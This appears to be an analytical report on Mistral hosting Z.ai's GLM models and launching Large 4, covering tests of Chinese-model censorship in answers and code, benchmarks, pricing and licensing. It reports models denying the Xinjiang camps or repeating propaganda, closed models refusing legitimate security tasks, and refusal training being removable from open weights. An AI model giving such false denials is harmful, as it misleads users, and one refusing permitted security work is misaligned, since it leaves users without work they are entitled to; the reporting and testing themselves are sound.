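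*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 American, French and Chinese models with ten prompts about Taiwan, in both Chinese and English. Only GPT-4o Mini got perfect scores in both languages. All the Chinese models failed, but so did GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

But a general slant in Chinese text is probably not enough to explain Medium's 69 denials, because the American models that Mendès France used for comparison denied the camps in only 2 of 138 answers. Another possible cause is training data written by Chinese models. Amália's developers had DeepSeek generate some of its safety data and used an Alibaba tool to sort it. Amália wrongly answered "no" to 26 of 36 questions about the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the 1989 shootings, while EuroLLM never did.

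That comparison strongly suggests that the problem arose in Amália's later training, though it doesn't separate the effect of DeepSeek's data from that of everything else the developers added. There is no evidence that Mistral trained Medium on such data. Using a Chinese architecture, as Mistral did for Large 3, would not give a model political views.

Medium's clean record on the camps in French and English does not show that it resists propaganda in general, either. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, tested Mistral's chatbot for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. She used false claims about the war in Iran that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-aligned outlets had promoted. Le Chat repeated them 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French.

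### Using GLM to write code

A developer who asks GLM to fix a payment form is unlikely to encounter political censorship. The 47% and 64% figures come from questions chosen because they are sensitive for the Chinese government, so they don't measure how often GLM fails at ordinary programming.

But some code has political content, such as a list of countries, labels for a map, sample articles for a news site or a database of detention centres. Mendès France gave two other Chinese models 17 such coding tasks in French, ran each task 15 times, and published the results in an article on 29 October. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused or followed Beijing's line in 58% of its answers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder did so in 29%.

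DeepSeek included Beijing's position in 51 of its 255 answers. One task was to write a web component listing the Xinjiang camps identified by an Australian research institute. DeepSeek never wrote it in 15 attempts, and in one answer it described the camps as legitimate vocational training centres. A programmer would notice that failure at once, but could more easily overlook a changed country label or a missing entry in a long file.

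These results don't carry over directly to GLM, especially since the two models differ so much from each other. The evidence on GLM-5.2 is more encouraging but thin. In June, Wong (2026) reported in *Good news! GLM 5.2 does NOT apply Chinese political censorship onto codes* that the model had left political statements in code alone unless it judged them factually wrong. It corrected a planted claim that the United States had won the Vietnam War. Wong's test was informal and used an earlier version than the one Mistral's customers were moving to in October.

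In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek wrote dangerous code 27% of the time when a request mentioned Tibet and 19% of the time when it did not, according to Mendès France. For a company considering GLM, a similar test would be more useful than asking about Tiananmen. The company could give GLM the same programming tasks with and without a sensitive place name and compare the results.

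### What a host can do without changing the weights

A host can easily warn its customers, but Mendès France wrote that none of the hosts he had checked did so. A useful warning would name the languages and topics affected, since GLM did worse in Chinese than in English and CTGT found the restrictions concentrated in a few topics. Mistral could also publish test results for each new version of GLM it adds.

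Hosts can also control a model's inputs and outputs. Infomaniak, a Swiss company whose assistant Euria runs partly on Qwen, told him that it uses instructions, filters and checks against other sources such as Wikipedia. Euria answered correctly in the few tests he ran. This approach suits a finished assistant better than an API, because developers who pay for an unmodified model may not want the host to add hidden instructions or rewrite the answers. Mistral could make such safeguards optional.

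A company could also use GLM only for code and send questions about politics or history to another model. Mistral Medium would be a reasonable choice for French or English questions about the camps, but a poor one for questions in Chinese.

Mistral could go further by changing the models' weights, which Z.ai's licence permits. Multiverse Computing says its altered version of GLM-5.1 kept the original's knowledge and reasoning ability. Mistral would have to repeat the work for every new GLM version and test whether it had removed the restrictions or only the most obvious refusals.

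### Chinese models in the French state

France's finance ministry faced the same problem in June with HéphAIstos, an assistant built on the Chinese model Qwen. About a hundred officials at the Treasury directorate had been trying it out for everyday tasks such as transcription. Some of them complained of slanted answers about China, according to L'Informaticien's *Bercy débranche Qwen AI après des soupçons de biais prochinois*. One senior official called the choice of model extremely serious because it could affect how staff advise the government on Chinese trade policy. The ministry stopped the trial on 23 June and switched to a Mistral model.

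The state's digital directorate, DINUM, kept Chinese models on its Albert platform. On the documentation page for DeepSeek V4 Flash, it warned that this non-European model might show "certain forms of censorship" in its answers and advised using it only for code. The page for Qwen3-Coder had no such warning. DINUM planned to remove Qwen3-Coder on 31 October and told that model's users to move to DeepSeek.

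Treating the two cases differently makes some sense, because Treasury officials advise on China and a slanted answer could directly affect their work, whereas most programming has nothing to do with the country. But DINUM was replacing Qwen3-Coder with DeepSeek, which did worse on sensitive questions. Mendès France asked each model twenty such questions in French, repeating each one twenty times. DeepSeek repeated the Chinese government's position or refused to answer 86% of the time, compared with 28% for Qwen3-Coder, and only 4% of DeepSeek's answers were correct.

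"Censorship" was also an incomplete description of the risk, because a warning about missing answers would not have prepared users for false ones. DeepSeek made false statements or repeated propaganda in 166 of its 400 answers, and readers may find these harder to recognise than refusals. Qwen3-Coder refused only 13 times, but it answered "no" all twenty times when asked whether there were internment camps in Xinjiang.

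DINUM had not replied to his questions when he published the results. Its warning was on a page for developers who build tools on Albert, so civil servants using those tools would see it only if the developers passed it on.

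## From hosting GLM to launching Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened the public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, eight weeks after announcing that it would host GLM-5.2, and published the weights on 29 October. The training dates make it unlikely that the hosting led to the model, although GLM gave Mistral something to sell while customers waited.

In its launch post, Mistral nicknamed the model "le Chonk", internet slang for a very fat cat and a nod to June's joke about "Le Chaton Fat". In *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*, Franzen (2026) asked Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, whether the joke had foreshadowed this model. Lample suggested that it was an initial version of the idea and that larger models would follow.

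### The model and the disputed figures

Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model that reads text and images and writes text. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that each token goes through four of 128 experts, plus one that processes every token. A separate component with 1.6 billion parameters converts images into a form the model can use. Mistral trained Large 4 on text in more than 160 languages, including all the official languages of the EU.

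The training took place in Mistral's own European data centres, which also ran the preview. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* that the training used about 10 megawatts of power. The number of chips grew by only about a quarter from the 3,000 older Nvidia H200s used to train Large 3, but each new chip is more powerful.

Reports differ on several of the basic figures.

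| Detail | Reported figures | Best figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1,000 or 1,050 billion | 1,050 billion |
| Active parameters | 49 or 52 billion | 49 billion, by Mistral's count |
| Context window | 256,000, 524,000 or 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips | 3,800 or 4,000 | 3,800 |
| Promised date for the weights | 26 October, 27 October or the end of the month | End of the month |

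The figures for total parameters and chips differ because of rounding. Mistral's model card lists 1.05 trillion parameters, which the launch post rounds to 1 trillion. Both counts of active parameters are correct. According to Maier, the higher one includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end. Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, a compressed version of the model for people to run themselves, uses the higher count in its name.

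Mistral's model card listed a context window of one million tokens at the preview, and the company's later card still did in December. Artificial Analysis listed 524,000 tokens, which Le Fil IA thought might describe an earlier preview. A leak in June gave the figure as 256,000.

In the launch post, Mistral promised the weights "by the end of the month". Franzen and Stanciuc both reported a more precise date of 27 October, but Mistral released the weights on 29 October.

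### A stricter licence than GLM's

The Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License allows anyone to download Large 4, change it and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. Maier describes the terms as a modified MIT licence and thinks the restriction is a reasonable business choice, though it means that Large 4 is not strictly open source.

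Z.ai and Scaleway therefore could not host Large 4 as freely as Mistral hosts GLM. If Z.ai had used a licence like Mistral's, Mistral would have needed a contract with Z.ai, which is on the US Entity List, to sell access to GLM.

### When training began

Franzen and Stanciuc both wrote that Mistral had trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months. Two months before the preview was 6 August, the date listed in Mistral's documentation for GLM-5.2's arrival on the platform. Even on this count, training was under way when Mistral announced the hosting on 11 August.

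Training probably began earlier than that. By 6 October, Artificial Analysis had already privately tested the preview, and professional graders had compared its code with that of four other models, so Mistral must have had a working version some time before the launch.

It is also unclear which stages the two months include. Reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that reinforces the model's successful approaches to tasks, was still running on 6 October. If the two months cover only the training before it, Mistral started in July or earlier. Mistral does not appear to have published a start date, so this is an estimate.

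Before training the model, Mistral also had to choose a design, prepare text in more than 160 languages and install the chips. Developers usually test their choices on smaller models first. A company could hardly do all of this in the few days between adding GLM-5.2 and starting a two-month training run.

Signs of a large model appeared before August. Mensch told lawmakers in May that Mistral was training its next generation of models, and in June he promised an open-weight model for the summer. Around the same time, leo (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, a post on X, that Mistral would release Large 4 in the coming weeks. Franzen notes that TechCrunch was also writing about a forthcoming large model by early July.

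The leak is hard to reconcile with the reported training time, because a model that started training in July or August could not have been weeks from release in mid-June. The leak may have been wrong about the date, or Mistral may have abandoned an earlier version and started again. Mistral could also have finished the first stage of training in the spring and spent the summer on reinforcement learning. Under all of these explanations, Mistral was working towards a large model before it hosted GLM. The leak was unconfirmed and described a much smaller context window, so it deserves less weight than Mensch's own promise.

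### What the hosting contributed

There is good evidence that GLM filled a gap in Mistral's catalogue. Medium 3.5 was Mistral's newest general-purpose model until October, and by then it had fallen well behind the best open models. In Mistral's launch figures for FinWorkBench, a test of finance work, Medium 3.5 scored 37%, GLM-5.3 scored 65% and Large 4 scored 67%. Until the preview opened, a customer doing this kind of work would probably have got much better results on Mistral's platform from Z.ai's model than from Mistral's own.

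But the wait for Large 4 doesn't fully explain why Mistral hosted GLM. Mistral made GLM-5.3 generally available on 28 September, eight days before the preview, when it must have known that Large 4 was about to launch. If it had wanted GLM only to cover the wait, it could have kept GLM-5.2 in place for another week.

The idea that GLM paid for Large 4 is much weaker. At Mensch's figure of $10 billion per gigawatt a year, 10 megawatts would cost about $17 million for two months. If Mistral had captured all of GLM-5.2's OpenRouter traffic at July's level, it would have earned about $14 million in revenue in the eight weeks between the hosting announcement and the preview, leaving $7 million at a 50% margin. Even this unrealistic share would have covered less than half of the training run's computing cost, with nothing left for salaries, data or earlier experiments. Most of the money would also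 have arrived after Mistral had committed the chips.

Hosting GLM gave Mistral some practice in serving very long requests but contributed little else to Large 4. Mistral trained the new model from scratch rather than starting from GLM's weights.

There is no good evidence that the hosting provoked the launch, and the dates count against it. Competition from GLM is a more plausible influence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Mistral would have had to compare itself with that model even without hosting it. Mistral's launch post compares Large 4 with both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Large 4's first list price was slightly below GLM-5.3's. The hosting might have affected that price or the launch date, but Mistral could have found GLM's price on any rival's website.

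### How Large 4 compares with GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 was the newest GLM model on Mistral's platform when the preview opened. On the DeepSWE coding test, Large 4 scored 62% and GLM-5.3 scored 61%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 57%, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 51%, and Beam, from the American company Reflection AI, scored 44%.

The one-point lead over GLM-5.3 means little. Artificial Analysis ran the test on Large 4, but Franzen traced the other models' figures to different sources. Those for GLM, Qwen and Beam matched Reflection AI's results, while DeepSeek's matched a test that Artificial Analysis had run inside OpenAI's Codex coding program. The program around a model determines how it reads files, runs commands and recovers from errors, so it can easily change a score by more than a point. Franzen added that the test's public leaderboard, which uses the best published configuration, showed different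 results.

Three more weeks of reinforcement learning followed before Mistral published the weights. In its release post, Mistral compared the finished model with newer rivals.

| Test | Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 19.7% | 17.8% | 17.3% | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 41% | 40% | 21% | 31% | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 51% | 36% | 41% | 57% | 34% |

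FrontierCode, a private test by the coding-agent company Cognition, measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. Large 4 came first among these models on both coding tests, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was less than half a point behind on one and GLM-5.3 was a point behind on the other. Large 4 led Beam, the only American model in the table, by a far wider margin.

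The clearest change since the preview is on Terminal-Bench, where the preview of Large 4 scored 28%. Mistral called the improvements in coding "massive", but the model's score on Artificial Analysis's combined Coding Agent Index fell from 49.8% in the preview to 48% at release. Mistral described the release's score as "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3.

The preview's 49.8% was the plain average of its scores on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and a third test, SWE-Atlas-QnA. If Artificial Analysis still calculated the index this way, a 13-point gain on Terminal-Bench should have raised it by more than four points. For the index to fall to 48%, the average of the other two scores would have to drop from about 60.5% to 51.5%. A change in the test conditions is a more likely cause than the model becoming worse at those tasks. Artificial Analysis had tested the preview privately, before it released the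 software for running the tests. The scores before and after release are therefore not a reliable measure of how much the extra training helped.

Surge AI, a data company, ran blind comparisons of code in which human graders preferred the finished Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 64% of the time each, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56% of the time. They preferred it to Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time. In the earlier evaluation, graders had given the preview 3.74 out of 5 and GLM-5.3 3.60, so by the graders' judgments Mistral had turned a small lead over GLM into a comfortable one. Mistral arranged that earlier evaluation with Surge and published both sets of results, so they are less independent than Artificial Analysis's scores.

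Large 4 looks weaker on a broader range of tasks. Maier reports that it scored 26 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, tenth of the 23 models compared. (This can't be compared with GLM-5.2's score of 51 in June, which was on an earlier version of the index.) Maier also points out that Mistral ranks Large 4 in its model card as the best open-weight model from the West but behind the leading Chinese ones. Mistral wrote in the launch post that Large 4 significantly outperformed open-weight models from the US and Europe, but Maier notes that this comparison leaves out the strongest open models, which are Chinese.

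### Price and tokens per task

Mistral's first list price for Large 4 was $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, with a 50% discount for the first two weeks. By 9 November, according to Maier, the regular price was $0.70 for input and $2.10 for output, close to the discounted launch price.

The last column of the table prices the same example coding task as before.

| Price per million tokens | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Example task |
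|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $0.14 | $4.40 | $0.61 |
| Large 4, list price at preview | $1.36 | $0.14 | $4.18 | $0.59 |
| Large 4, launch discount | $0.68 | $0.07 | $2.09 | $0.30 |
| Large 4, after release | $0.70 | $0.07 | $2.10 | $0.30 |

The comparison assumes both models use the same number of tokens. Artificial Analysis had found the preview very verbose, which would have made it more expensive to use than its price suggested. Mistral says the extra training made the model less verbose. On Terminal-Bench, the finished model used 30% fewer output tokens than the preview. On the Coding Agent Index, it used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 for about the same score.

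If that saving applied equally to all three kinds of token in the example, the task would cost about $0.16 with Large 4, roughly a quarter of its cost with GLM-5.3. Real savings will vary, because Mistral's figure is an average over benchmark tasks. Customers can also choose between low, medium and high reasoning modes, which control how much reasoning text the model generates before it answers. High is the default, so a customer with simple tasks could save money by choosing a lower mode.

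For customers who use Mistral's API, the lower price and shorter answers have largely dealt with LeMagIT's objection to the cost of inference. A company that runs the model itself also benefits from shorter answers, but still needs about a terabyte of memory to hold the weights.

### Cyberdefence and misuse

Mistral heavily promoted Large 4 for defending computer systems. Open weights avoid two problems that Mistral described in its launch post: closed models may refuse legitimate security work, as Hugging Face had found before it turned to GLM-5.2, and losing access to a model during an attack is itself a security risk.

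The preview scored 82% on a test that requires a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Mistral called this the highest score of any model, but acknowledged that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had refused the task. Maier therefore reads the result as partly a measure of refusal policy, which seems right. A security team can learn from it which model will do the work, but not which would do it best if none refused.

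Mistral says in its summary of the release that Large 4 leads open-weight benchmarks in defensive security, but the Cyber Index chart in the same post contradicts this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56%, compared with 51% for Large 4. GLM-5.3 Flash, which Mistral sells for less than a quarter of Large 4's price, scored 50%.

Attackers can use the same skills, so Mistral trained the model to tell defensive requests from malicious ones. It reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests across three sets of test prompts, compared with 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. During the preview, only selected security companies, other vetted partners and public authorities could use a version with lighter moderation.

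These refusals offer limited protection once the weights are public because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, as Maier notes. According to Maier, Mistral also reported some misuse in live traffic and said it was adjusting its safeguards. It can do that on its own servers, but it can't monitor downloaded copies, and it doesn't monitor API customers who have zero data retention.

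Publishing Large 4 probably added little to what skilled attackers could already do, because two open-weight models scored higher on the Cyber Index. For the same reason, it helps defenders less, except those whose employers or governments rule out Chinese models.

### The comeback in the press

Several outlets presented the launch as a recovery. Lellouche wrote that Mistral "fait son grand retour" (is making its big comeback). Franzen reported Mistral's view that Large 4 pushed the company back towards the open-weight frontier. Lausson presented the later release of the weights as a promise kept. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, emphasised the model's gains in coding and cyberdefence scores from the three weeks of extra training.

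LeMagIT was more cautious, writing that Large 4 came close to the big Chinese models but could not compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Maier called the model "a real jump for Mistral" but "mid-pack overall".

"Comeback" is a fair description of Large 4 relative to Mistral's own position in the spring. The model scored 30 points higher than Medium 3.5 on the finance test and matched the best open models in coding. In general ability, Mistral was still behind the leading Chinese developers and further behind the closed models.

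The launch weakened one criticism of the hosting, that Mistral had added GLM because its own models weren't good enough. That was largely true of coding in August, but by the end of October Mistral had its own coding model that matched GLM-5.3 and cost half as much per token.

Critics who objected to GLM's origin had less reason to change their minds. On 7 November, nine days after Mistral released Large 4's weights, Mendès France published his sharpest attack, and he also criticised Large 4's refusals in Chinese. Large 4 gives customers a strong European-trained alternative, but Mistral still sells GLM under the promise of sovereignty that Le Recul had objected to. It is unclear whether Le Recul now sees the hosting differently.

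### Large 4 and GLM on the same platform

Mistral kept offering GLM models after launching Large 4. On the day of the preview, the Large 4 model card listed GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 among other models customers might consider. Mistral added GLM-5.3 Flash 16 days later and GLM-5.4 on 2 December, and it now lists GLM-5.4 beside Large 4 as one of its top options.

Mistral was quicker to replace its own older models. Mistral (2025) marked Large 3 as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and named Large 4 as its replacement. GLM-5.2 was due to retire on the same day, but Mistral directed GLM-5.2 users to GLM-5.3. This alone is weak evidence that Mistral wanted to keep two separate lines of models, because it announced GLM-5.2's retirement a week before the preview, when it could hardly have sent customers to Large 4. The two GLM models it added later are stronger evidence, since by then it could have recommended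 Large 4 instead.

Mistral has a financial reason to keep GLM. At the prices after release, it earns twice as much per token from GLM-5.3 as from Large 4. GLM-5.3 also uses fewer active parameters, 40 billion compared with 49 billion. By this rough measure, Mistral earns about two and a half times as much from GLM-5.3 for the same amount of computation. The calculation leaves out differences in memory use and efficiency between the models, but they would have to be large to reverse the result.

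Large 4 has commercial advantages that its price per token doesn't show. Rival hosts can't undercut Mistral on Large 4 without a licence from Mistral. Mistral also decides when to improve the model and plans to build a new generation of specialised models on it. It can therefore afford to charge less for Large 4 if the lower price attracts customers who later pay for custom versions.

Customers have fewer reasons to choose GLM than they did in August. GLM-5.3 costs twice as much per token as Large 4 and has about the same coding score. Some customers will keep it because they have built and tested products around it, and others may want the MIT licence so that they can later offer the model as a service. GLM-5.3 Flash is more clearly useful as a cheap model for simpler work, since the example task costs about $0.08 with it and $0.30 with Large 4.

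Large 4 caught up with GLM-5.3 at the end of October, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 less than four weeks later, giving customers another reason to compare the two developers' models. A platform with both lines can offer whichever is ahead at the time, which Mistral could not do in the spring.
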